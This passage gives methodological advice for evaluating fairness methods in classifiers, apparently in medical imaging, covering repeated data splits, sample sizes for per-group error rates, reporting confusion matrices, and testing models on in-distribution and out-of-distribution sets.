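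Researchers should run every configuration on the same repeated splits, calculate the difference between the combination and the best single method in it on each split, and report how much that difference varies. They must use separate validation data to choose the best single method and the best combination. Repeating the splits can't make up for a small group, however. If a group's real false negative rate is 30%, the test data must include about 2,100 actual positive cases from that group to estimate the rate with a standard error of one percentage point. With 100 such cases, the standard error is 4.6 points.

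The false positive and false negative rates for each group would show whether a smaller gap comes from helping one group or harming the other. Publishing the four counts in each group's confusion matrix would be better still. Readers could then calculate whichever fairness measure they prefer, and see when a classifier has high accuracy only because it gives nearly everyone the same label. The groups should include those defined by protected attributes and any others that might reveal the cause of the gap, such as patients with and without chest drains.

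Researchers should test the same trained models on both an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test set, without retuning in between. This helps distinguish the removal of a shortcut from real damage to the model. The comparison can still mislead if the labels in both sets have the same bias. Researchers can check for that by relabelling a random sample of the cases on which the baseline and the combined model disagree.
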